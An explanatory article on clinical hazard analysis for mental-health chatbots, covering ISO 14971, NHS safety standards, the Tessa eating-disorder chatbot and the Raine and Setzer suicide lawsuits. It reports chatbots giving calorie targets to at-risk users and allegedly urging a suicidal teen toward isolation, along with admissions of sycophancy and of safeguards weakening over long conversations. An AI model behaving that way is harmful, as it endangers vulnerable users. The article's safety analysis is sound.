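# Clinical hazard analysis of chatbots used for mental health support

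## How clinical hazard analysis works

In clinical hazard analysis, hospitals and medical device makers list the ways a product could hurt a patient, control those hazards, argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the product after release. Engineers developed structured methods for this, such as fault tree analysis, after the Second World War. BSI, the British standards body, attributes that largely to the growth of aviation and worries about nuclear power plants. Health care later adopted the same approach for infusion pumps, X-ray machines and eventually software.

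Clinical hazard analysis might also catch harmful advice from a chatbot (software that converses with a user in ordinary language) when people use it for mental health support. Whether it could do so in a particular incident depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the hazard, what control would have addressed it, whether anyone had a duty to apply that control, and how the harm came to light.

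Many people are exposed to any hazards these chatbots pose. On 23 November 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, announced a new scheme for testing how to regulate this kind of technology. According to its press release, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The MHRA attributed the figure only to "recent research", but it almost certainly comes from Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, which has the same number and wording. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for the charity between 27 October and 3 November 2025. The figure was therefore a year old when the MHRA published it, and it counts occasional users as well as regular ones.

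In the same poll, two-thirds of users found the chatbot beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. However, 11% reported harmful information about suicide, 11% said the chatbot had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The sample included about 740 users, so the last figure rests on fewer than 70 people, who judged for themselves what the chatbot had caused. These answers are weak evidence of how often chatbots injure people, but they are a rather good list of hazards to investigate.

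Other polls differ from the headline figure. *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) reports a YouGov survey in which 59% of UK adults said they would never use a chatbot to talk about their mental health, whereas only 37% of Mental Health UK's respondents ruled out future use. Wording probably explains much of the gap, because someone who asks ChatGPT how to get to sleep is supporting their wellbeing but might not call it talking about their mental health. In the United States, a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University found that 53.6% used AI to help manage stress (Open Minds, *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*).

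Two British surveys from July 2026 are more directly relevant to safety because they measured how many people used chatbots instead of other support. BACP, the professional body for counsellors, found that 46% of 16–24-year-olds had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health. The charity Mind found that 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year did so instead of seeking more formal support, such as NHS talking therapies. People who use a chatbot in place of a therapist or friend lose the safeguard of someone who might notice that something is wrong.

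Chatbots also differ in how they produce replies and in what they are sold for. A scripted chatbot picks from replies written in advance, so a clinician can read every sentence it could send. A generative chatbot composes its replies with a language model, so its maker can review only a sample of them. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not sold for health use, yet 66% of the users in the Mental Health UK poll named this kind, compared with 29% for specialist products such as Wysa or Woebot.

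### From intended use to residual risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for this work in medical devices. Its third edition is ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), and a companion guide, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), explains how to apply it.

The analysis starts with intended use, because what counts as a hazard depends on how the product is used. The companion guide adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses the maker did not intend but could predict. A maker may describe its chatbot as a tool for everyday stress, but any clinician could predict that some people will open it in crisis, at night, when nobody else is awake. Writing "not for emergencies" in the terms of use narrows the intended use but does not change the foreseeable misuse.

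The next step is hazard identification, for which the standard defines three terms that people often confuse. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, says information causes most of the confusion, because an incorrect display can harm people only indirectly, through what someone does or fails to do after reading it.

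Nearly everything a chatbot can do to a person falls into this class. If a chatbot tells users they can safely stop an antidepressant overnight, the bad advice is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a person who takes that drug reads the advice while deciding whether to stop. The harm is withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. A reader who takes no medication can see the same advice and come to no harm. The risk therefore always depends on the reader's situation as well as the wording of the reply, and an analyst who looks only at transcripts sees only part of the sequence that leads to harm.

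One harm can also lead to another. A relapse may lead to a lost job, and the lost job to a suicide attempt. Johner Institute points out that each consequence in such a series can count as a harm under the definition, so the analyst has to decide which one to rate. Rating the relapse gives a much lower severity rating than rating the suicide attempt.

Risk, in the standard's sense, combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The usual diagram splits the probability in two:

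P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazard leads to a hazardous situation, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. Analysts multiply P1 by P2 to get the overall probability of harm. They rate severity separately because including it in the multiplication could give a common annoyance and a rare death the same score.

In an online exchange, Bills and O'Leary (2023), *Probability of Occurrence*, O'Leary argued that nobody should ever use the split between P1 and P2 in real work: "The concept is pedagogical and not practical." The diagram is in an annex to the standard that creates no requirements, so makers don't have to use the split. For chatbots, though, it seems worth keeping, because the evidence for P1 and P2 comes from different sources. A maker can estimate much of P1 by testing the software. P2 depends on the person, including how ill they are, who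 else is in the house, and whether they believe what they read. Software tests can't measure this, and it would be unethical to run the experiment on people in crisis. The companion guide has advice on risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and a new generative chatbot will have several of these.

The word "probability" is also ambiguous, which matters more for chatbots than for most hospital equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 produces a hazardous situation and one such situation in 10,000 ends in a death. P(harm) is then one in ten million per conversation, but for a service that carries five million conversations a week, the expected number of deaths is 26 a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) identifies this ambiguity in European AI law, where the same system can look low-risk per interaction and high-risk across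 a population. The result also depends on how analysts handle uncertainty. To estimate the chance that a system leads a user to self-harm, a cautious analyst can take the upper end of the confidence interval, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can take the lower end, and both would be following a recognisable method.

The next step is to choose risk controls, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard if possible and to reduce the risk if not. Elimination is sometimes easy with a scripted chatbot, because the maker can find the bad reply and delete it. A generative chatbot has no stored reply to delete. Its maker can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who uses it, but these measures only reduce the risk.

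The risk that remains after controls are in place is the residual risk, and someone has to take responsibility for it. In British practice, that person must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must then tell users about the residual risk in the instructions, manual or labelling. After release, the manufacturer collects and acts on safety information (post-market surveillance), and everyone involved should revisit the hazard list if an unexpected problem appears.

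### The NHS standards and whom they bind

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards of its own, first introduced in 2009. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them, such as hospital trusts and GP practices. The manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered health or care professional. The officer reviews the risks and gives clinical sign-off before anyone uses the system on patients.

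Clinical hazard analysis produces two main documents. The hazard log is a running record of each hazard, its causes, its controls, and its risk rating before and after control. The clinical safety case report sets out the argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), written for NHS England, compares the disclosure rules. A device maker's ISO 14971 file is proprietary and need not be shown to the hospital that buys the device, but the NHS standard DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to hand over its safety case report, along with any controls the hospital must put in place itself. The NHS standards are also narrower than ISO 14971, since they cover only risk to patients.

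Ratings come from a matrix. The version below is from the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a specification for shared care records.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

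A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce it. A 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable where the cost of further reduction outweighs the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. The consequence category depends partly on how many patients are harmed. One death is Major and several are Catastrophic. The scheme also covers psychological harm, rating severe psychological trauma as Considerable for one patient and Major for more than one.

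With the invented numbers from earlier, the same chatbot, with the same P1 and P2, gets a different score depending on the unit of counting. Per conversation, a death is close to a negligible possibility and affects one person, so the likelihood is Very low and the severity is Major, which gives a score of 2. Across the service over a year, deaths are almost certain and there are many of them, so the likelihood is Very high and the severity is Catastrophic, which gives a score of 5. A matrix like this works well enough for a records system in one hospital, where everybody more or less knows what "possible" means, but for a chatbot with millions of users, the choice of unit largely determines the score.

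The standards reach fewer chatbots than one might expect. NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* sets out the tests in order. The product must have public funding at some stage, in development or in deployment, for use in England. It must support health or adult social care, and the guidance does not count wellbeing and lifestyle advice as either. It must influence the direct care of patients in something close to real time. If the maker sells it as a medical device, device law takes over, and the DCB standards apply as well only where the device sits inside a health IT system. Shahidipour confirms that standalone software devices fall outside them even when the NHS deploys them. (What makes a chatbot a medical device in the first place is a separate legal test.)

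Those tests rule out most of the products in the survey early on. ChatGPT used at home on a personal account fails the first test because the NHS did not commission it. A privately sold wellbeing app fails for the same reason, and would fail the second test even if the NHS paid for it. A standalone therapy app that counts as a device needs a hazard analysis under device law rather than under these standards. The standards therefore bind only chatbots that an NHS service offers as part of its own systems. NHS Digital "strongly" recommends them to everyone else but does not require them.

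Even within that territory, the two documents have less legal force than the word "standard" suggests. Both are information standards under section 250 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2012*. For years the duty was to "have regard to" such standards, and NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that a provider with a justification did not have to comply. Parliament changed the wording to "must comply" from 7 July 2025, and a further amendment extended the regime to IT suppliers from 5 February 2026. If the Secretary of State suspects that a supplier is not complying with a standard that applies to it, the amended Act allows a written notice, with at least 28 days to comply, and a public statement naming the supplier.

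DCB0129 and DCB0160 do not yet use these powers. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must still only have regard to the current standards, and future revisions are likely to use the stronger duty. Elsewhere the NHS is less careful. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* describes compliance as "required", and the step-by-step guidance calls both standards "legally mandated". The national review is the most specific of the three and the one to rely on. In practice, much of the pressure to comply comes from purchasing, because NHS buyers routinely check for DCB0129 compliance before they sign a contract.

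The current versions of the standards date from 2018, well before anyone offered patients a generative chatbot. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held between January and July 2025 identified AI governance as a critical gap. They also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live and considered the current means of enforcing compliance insufficient. NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, asking whether the standards should apply to medical devices, whether to keep the clinical safety officer, and whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI. It has promised a report on the responses. A revision that brought in medical devices could extend the standards to standalone therapy chatbots, but ChatGPT used at home would remain outside them.

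### One row of a hazard log

The row below is an illustration, not a manufacturer's work, and a clinical safety officer could dispute every rating. It describes a hypothetical NHS talking-therapies service that offers a generative chatbot inside its patient portal. The likelihood rating covers one year in that service alone.

The NHS template has a column for "existing controls", and Safehand (2026), a consultancy that trains people in these standards, finds that organisations fill it in very differently. The official guidance describes existing controls as measures "currently in place". Read literally, this definition makes every new safeguard an existing control on the day it goes live, so the safeguard lowers the initial rating when it should lower the residual one. The row follows Safehand's convention, under which existing controls are only those the clinical setting already provides,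 such as professional training and normal procedure. Anything else counts as an added control.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults on the waiting list practise mood exercises between appointments |
| Hazard | Chatbot misses an indirect statement of suicidal intent, such as a user's remark that they have found a home for the dog and everything is sorted now |
| Causes | Developers tested mainly with explicit statements; the meaning lies across several messages, none alarming alone; the model's instructions favour upbeat coaching; the user writes in slang or a second language |
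| Hazardous situation | A person at acute risk gets a cheerful, ordinary reply and no prompt towards help |
| Effect | Delay in reaching help; self-injury or death |
| Existing controls | A therapist screens for risk at referral; staff explain that the chatbot is not a crisis service; the appointment letter carries a crisis number |
| Initial rating | Consequence Major, likelihood Medium, risk 3 |
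| Added controls (maker) | A second model reads the whole conversation and flags possible risk; on a flag, the chatbot drops the exercise, asks directly about suicide and shows crisis contacts; a crisis button stays on screen at all times; clinicians write a set of indirect statements, and the maker runs it before every model update |
| Added controls (service) | A duty clinician receives flags and calls the patient; staff read a weekly sample of conversations that raised no flag |
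| Residual rating | Consequence Major, likelihood Low, risk 3 |

The score stays the same because the matrix gives a single death a 3 at both Medium and Low likelihood. A service could add every control in the table and prevent deaths without lowering the score. The score falls to 2 only if the service rates likelihood as Very low, "negligible or nearly negligible". A service may be tempted to claim that rating, but nothing in the row would support it without evidence on how often the flagging works.

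The limited evidence is reason for caution. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the model tested acknowledged risk in the first turn 85% of the time when a prompt expressed past self-injury without suicidal intent. When the prompt expressed past suicidal thoughts, the rate was 27% (95% confidence interval about 16% to 43%), so the model may have failed to acknowledge risk in the first turn between 57% and 84% of the time. It became more likely to acknowledge risk as the conversation went on and the user disclosed more. Newer models may do better, but an indirect sign, such as a remark about the dog, is presumably harder to catch than a reference to suicidal thoughts.

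The controls are also less independent than their number suggests. The direct question, the crisis contacts that follow it and the duty clinician's call all happen only after a flag. If the second model misses the remark about the dog, all three fail, so together they offer little more protection than one. The crisis button and the therapist's screening do not depend on a flag, so they should carry more weight than their minor place in the table suggests. The weekly sample probably comes too late to help the person concerned, but it is how the service would learn that the flags are missing people.

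Controls can create new hazards. A second model that flags messages too readily will interrupt people who say they have sorted out the dog and mean nothing more by it, and some of them will stop telling the chatbot anything. This hazard belongs in a new row. Controls can also have legal consequences. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient support chatbots under EU device law, describes a dilemma for makers whose questionnaires ask about self-harm. They can ignore the answers and risk liability, or add safeguards that turn the product into a medical device. Automatic alerts to a clinician, like those in the original row, would probably put the product in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class.

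### What the safety case adds, and the charge of paperwork

A long, tidy hazard log can still be wrong. The safety case must explain what the log does not: why these hazards were included and not others, and why a residual risk score of 3 is low enough to go live. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal idea to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describe a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular setting. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims beneath, and test results or records at the bottom.

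For the row above, the top claim would be that the risk from missed indirect statements is as low as reasonably practicable in this service. Other claims support it, and reviewers can challenge each one separately. One is that the list of causes is complete enough, because clinicians and former patients built it by going through real conversations. Another is that the second model catches most indirect statements, including those from patients who write in a second language, with test results as evidence. A third is that duty clinicians respond in time, with drill records as evidence.

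The last claim, that further risk reduction is impractical, is the hardest to justify. A small service could have a clinician read every conversation. If it decides not to, the reason is probably cost, and it has to state that in the safety case, where the buyer and the clinical safety officer can challenge it. The hazard log had only a risk score. The hazards also have to be assessed together in the safety case, because each row of the log covers only one. Twenty hazards, each rated a tolerable 2, may together make a product too risky to release.

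The standard criticism of hazard analysis is that it becomes paperwork. A company decides to launch, then writes a document justifying that decision and concludes that the risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety" and cite a 2008 complaint about safety cases as "shelf-ware". They also discuss Greenblatt, a critic from AI safety research, who argues that developers of advanced AI should put their effort into collecting evidence and worries about how writing safety cases affects people's thinking. The conditions for the problem exist in health IT. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints the clinical safety officer who signs off its product. According to Safehand's *What is DCB 0129?*, the documents for one product commonly exceed 30,000 words, and staff at a busy hospital may not read them closely.

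Feakins and colleagues reply that the critics are describing safety cases done badly. A proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the product is retired, and its main purpose is to gather evidence about risk, which is roughly what Greenblatt wants. They compare this to aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development. The tests before release are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe, and a developer who builds first and then reports finding nothing wrong has skipped most of that argument.

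This defence of the method is persuasive, but it helps less with mental health chatbots because many makers start from a language model that another company trained. The chatbot's maker may know little about the early decisions over what text went into the model and what behaviour its training rewarded. It can add filters and run tests, but it cannot supply the through-life evidence on which the defence depends. Through no particular fault of its own, it ends up doing something close to what Feakins and colleagues criticise.

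A buyer who sees only the finished report will struggle to tell a real safety case from one written only for show, since both look complete and are worded confidently. The dates in the hazard log are harder to fake. If every row was added in the two weeks before launch and no rating has risen since, the log probably didn't influence the product. A log showing that someone raised a rating after a bad conversation, and held back an update because of it, is much better evidence that people were using it.

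## Tessa: the eating-disorder chatbot that gave diet advice

On 30 May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline because it had been giving users weight-loss tips. Researchers had tested Tessa in a randomised trial and read tens of thousands of its users' messages. But the company that ran Tessa had since changed how the chatbot produced answers, so this evidence came from an earlier version.

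### The version the researchers tested

NEDA funded the project in 2018, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead it. Her team turned an established prevention course into a text conversation with an introduction and eight sessions, on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. The chatbot ran on software from X2AI, which later renamed itself Cass. The course was for women aged 18 to 30 at high risk of an eating disorder, and the researchers' screening questionnaire excluded anyone who seemed to have one already.

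*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell about a fifth of a standard deviation further in the chatbot group at both three and six months, which is a small effect. Women in that group also had about twice the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder at six months (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but the result was respectable for a free program that needed no staff in the conversation.

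The team also reviewed transcripts monthly for six months to find bad replies, covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user answered "Don't eat", and the scripted reply suggested a pat on the back for the hard work. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, but the new reply still did not address the user's plan to stop eating.

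*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an AI algorithm assessed the tone of each message to shape the reply. However, people had written every reply in advance, so a clinician could confirm that none contained a calorie target.

### What changed after the trial

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Tessa was for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who appeared to have one. Later that year Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa, which could then compose answers that nobody had read beforehand. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described the change as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer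 feature".

Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says Cass never told NEDA about the change and NEDA would not have approved it. She says NEDA believed Tessa was still running on the original closed system. It is unclear from the published accounts who is right.

There were warnings before May 2023. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity. They showed Tessa encouraging her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Someone quickly removed the wording. Rauws says it was part of the prewritten script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. A dated record of every change to the script would have settled this. Rauws also describes a second complaint, in early 2023, about an answer from the generative feature. He says NEDA reported it to Cass, but Thompson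 says she doesn't know which incident he means.

NEDA had run a human helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. On 31 March 2023, four days after the helpline staff formally notified NEDA of their vote to unionise, managers told them the helpline would close. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that NEDA denied any connection with the union. NEDA said that contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic, that volunteers without crisis training were hearing from suicidal people, and that some messages waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. The board chair told staff to expect "a transition to Tessa". Thompson later said that NEDA never meant the chatbot to replace the helpline, but people who read about the closure could reasonably have thought otherwise.

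One of those readers was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it suggested ideas including "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it recommended losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that Maxwell says she had told Tessa about her eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar advice. When Maxwell posted about her experience, NEDA's head of communications called the post "a flat out lie", then apologised after seeing the screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after receiving them.

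NEDA and Cass partly blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick the chatbot during a 600% surge in traffic, but weight is an ordinary thing to ask an eating disorder charity's chatbot about. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal for *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) that Cass had counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. That percentage is not very informative, because a single conversation can contain many messages (Maxwell's lasted 35 minutes) and most messages in any chat give no advice. Neither organisation published how often Tessa gave diet advice when someone asked about weight, which would be a more useful figure.

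### Why ordinary diet advice is a hazard here

Tessa's figures were conventional. *Losing Weight*, a page for the general public from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week. The CDC's *Steps for Losing Weight* still gives the same weekly rate.

For people with an eating disorder, the same advice can work against treatment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, says weight gain is key to recovery from anorexia and that clinicians should offer dietary counselling only as part of a multidisciplinary approach. For binge eating disorder, it tells therapists to advise patients not to try to lose weight during treatment, because dieting is likely to trigger a binge. Clinicians call diet advice contraindicated for these patients, meaning that their condition makes it unsafe. In the risk formula,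 P2 (the probability that the situation leads to harm) is close to zero for most adults who read a calorie target, but much higher for someone already restricting food.

Rauws said that Cass limited the feature's data to authoritative sources and that answers came with disclaimers, which in this case recommended consulting a healthcare provider. Neither safeguard addresses this hazard. An authoritative source written for the general public would suggest a calorie deficit of 500 to 1,000, and a person who wants to restrict can use that number without consulting a doctor. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which Fitzsimmons-Craft co-wrote, did not treat a disclaimer as sufficient when the response still gave harmful advice.

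Their results also suggest that newer models don't reliably recognise these users unless told about the disorder. They put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three models whose weights anyone can download. Safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the user's profile disclosed an eating disorder, but many people don't disclose one or don't recognise it. The models were also less cautious with users who gave a high body mass index, by about 15 points in two models and 25 in the third. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) had a specialist clinician review 268 answers from smaller, older models. The clinician judged up to about 30% of answers unsafe when the request was neutral, and 68.2% in risky contexts. Those rates are a poor guide to the best current products, but Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026), in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*,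 were still reporting the problem in December.

### What change control would have required

A safety case stops being valid when the product or its setting changes. Change control is the procedure for noticing this before release. For Tessa, Cass would have started by telling NEDA and the researchers in writing what the upgrade did and asking whether it affected safety. The upgrade clearly did, because the main protection against harmful wording was that a person had approved every sentence.

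The next step is to reopen the hazard log and find every row that lists the script as a control. That control no longer works for answers the new feature generates, so each of those hazards needs a new rating for the product's actual users. The illustrative ratings below apply the NHS matrix to one hazard, a reply that recommends a calorie deficit.

| Product and users | Consequence | Likelihood | Score |
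|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot, adults with no eating disorder | Minor | Low | 1 |
| Scripted Tessa, women at high risk | Major | Very low | 2 |
| Generative Tessa, women at high risk | Major | High | 4 |

The consequence is Major because the advice could push more than one woman into a serious illness. The likelihood was Very low for the scripted version because reviewers could check the script for calorie targets. For the new version, High is a cautious guess, because women chosen for their worries about weight will certainly ask how to lose it, and nobody had measured how many would follow the advice. Major and High together give a score of 4, which is unacceptable under the NHS scheme, so the release would stop.

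Cass could then have eliminated the hazard by leaving the feature switched off for Tessa. This was probably feasible because Chan and colleagues had already disabled other platform functions that interrupted the course. If Cass wanted to keep the feature, it could have blocked calorie and weight targets, sent questions about dieting to a prewritten reply, and had clinicians write test questions in the language of people with eating disorders. Cass would then have added the test results to a revised safety case, which would also have stated that the 2021 trial provided no evidence about the new feature. A clinical safety officer at Cass would have signed the safety case, and NEDA would have checked it against its own service before the update went live. Users would have kept the old version in the meantime, so waiting would have had little downside.

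In January 2020, Chan and colleagues added a reminder for Tessa users who had not entered an ID, and the change unexpectedly broke the function that let people stop the chatbot's messages. They recommended reviewing transcripts regularly even after a program is final, because any change can introduce new faults.

### What Cass and NEDA should each have caught

It is fairer to judge both organisations by what a competent reviewer could have written in the hazard log in 2022, before the upgrade, than by the screenshots everyone has now seen. Chan and colleagues had already published their paper, which included the "Don't eat" exchange. They also described an AI-driven chatbot as the natural next step if Tessa proved effective, and gave limited resources as one reason for using a script. Generative answers therefore did not look reckless then, even to Tessa's designers. A reviewer could not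 have predicted the exact advice or how often it would appear, but could have foreseen the hazard, knowing that these users worried about their weight and that nobody would approve the new answers in advance.

As the maker, Cass bears most of the responsibility for the upgrade. It knew what the feature did, could test it, and was the only party that could switch it off. Even if the contract allowed the change, that would not show the change was safe for this group.

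If Thompson's account is right, NEDA didn't know about the upgrade and so could not have assessed it. It could still have treated the October complaint as a sign that the script had changed since the researchers wrote it, and asked Cass for a list of changes. It could also have continued the transcript reviews, which had taken the researchers no more than 60 hours over six months.

NEDA also had sole control over the decision to close the helpline, which should have led to the hazard log being reopened even if the software had stayed the same. The designers had built Tessa for adults who were not yet ill, but the helpline's callers included people who were already ill, some of them children and some suicidal. Screening could not fully separate the two groups. Chan and colleagues report that the questionnaire used in the research detected 90% of anorexia cases but only 55% of purging disorder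 cases. A chatbot for people who already have a disorder needs its own design and evidence. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues later ran a trial of a scripted chatbot for people awaiting treatment (*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, 2025).

The NHS standards would have divided these duties clearly between Cass, under DCB0129, and NEDA, under DCB0160, but they don't apply to an American charity's website. US device rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. The two organisations argued publicly about their contract, not about any regulation, and neither cited a rule requiring a safety review of the upgrade or the helpline's closure. The last formal check on record was a university ethics board's approval of the research, which did not cover the service NEDA launched afterwards.

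Two outsiders with professional knowledge, rather than anyone whose job was to monitor Tessa, made the problem public. They were testing the chatbot, so their posts document a hazard and not an injury. Maxwell said that if she had used Tessa while she was ill, "I don't believe I would be here today." A user who was ill might not have complained. Wang and colleagues explain that people with eating disorders often see weight loss as a personal goal and not as a symptom. Such a user might well have been grateful for a calorie target from Tessa.

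## ChatGPT and Character.AI: two teenage deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Unlike the Tessa case, the two best-known chatbot lawsuits each concern a teenager's death, and the parties dispute how much the chatbot contributed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework.

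No court has decided whether either chatbot caused a death. Setzer's mother settled her case, and the Raines' case was still pending in December 2026. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from the families' lawyers, who chose which messages to quote. The companies have admitted a few things, and judges have ruled on points of law.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents' revised lawsuit, Adam was telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts by late 2024. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, and its memory feature had stored his age. His parents allege that its replies drew him away from his family. When Adam said he was close to his brother, ChatGPT answered that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he thought of leaving a sign in his room so someone would stop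 him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it.

The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger and nobody acted. Its moderation tool, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. These figures appeared in the original complaint in August 2025, before OpenAI had to hand over any records. OpenAI lets outside developers use the same tool, so the lawyers may have run it on Adam's saved chats themselves. In that case, the figures show what the tool could detect, not what anyone at OpenAI saw at the time. The tool was also inconsistent, giving a score of 0% to an image from Adam's last night that the lawyers consider plain evidence of danger.

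OpenAI has come closest to admitting a fault over long conversations. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might point to a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. The lawyers cite this statement together with two test results that OpenAI published alongside its next model, GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The two tests used different prompts, so length may not explain the whole drop, but the single-prompt test alone would not have shown a problem.

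The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was explaining an update that it released two weeks after Adam died.

Much of the case rests on a change to OpenAI's written rules for its models. The lawyers say that from 2022 ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. In May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model not to "change or quit the conversation". But the 2022 rule, as the lawyers reproduce it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a teenager saying that he feels suicidal. The later rules also told the model to offer crisis resources and not to encourage or enable self-harm. Still, OpenAI had replaced a simple rule with two instructions that could conflict, one to stay in the conversation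 and the other to do no harm. A developer that makes a change like that should reopen its hazard log, as should have happened with Tessa's upgrade.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied causing the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued mainly that Adam had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company accused the family of quoting selectively and told PolitiFact that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal, so nobody outside the case can check either side's selection until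 a judge unseals them.

The 100 referrals are evidence both for and against OpenAI. They show that the control operated but repeatedly failed to connect him with help. A design that took account of this history would have switched to a different response much earlier.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her son grew attached to a character modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, which acted as his romantic partner and had sexual conversations with him. He also used characters presented as counsellors, including one called Therapist. According to Garcia, the partner character brought up suicide again after he had mentioned it. In their last exchange, he spoke of coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so.

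In published excerpts, the same character had earlier told him not to hurt himself. The software could apparently respond to a plain statement of intent, but it responded to the indirect one as part of a love story. The same failure appears in the earlier hazard log row where a user mentions finding a home for the dog. Role play makes this failure more likely because almost any sentence can be part of the plot.

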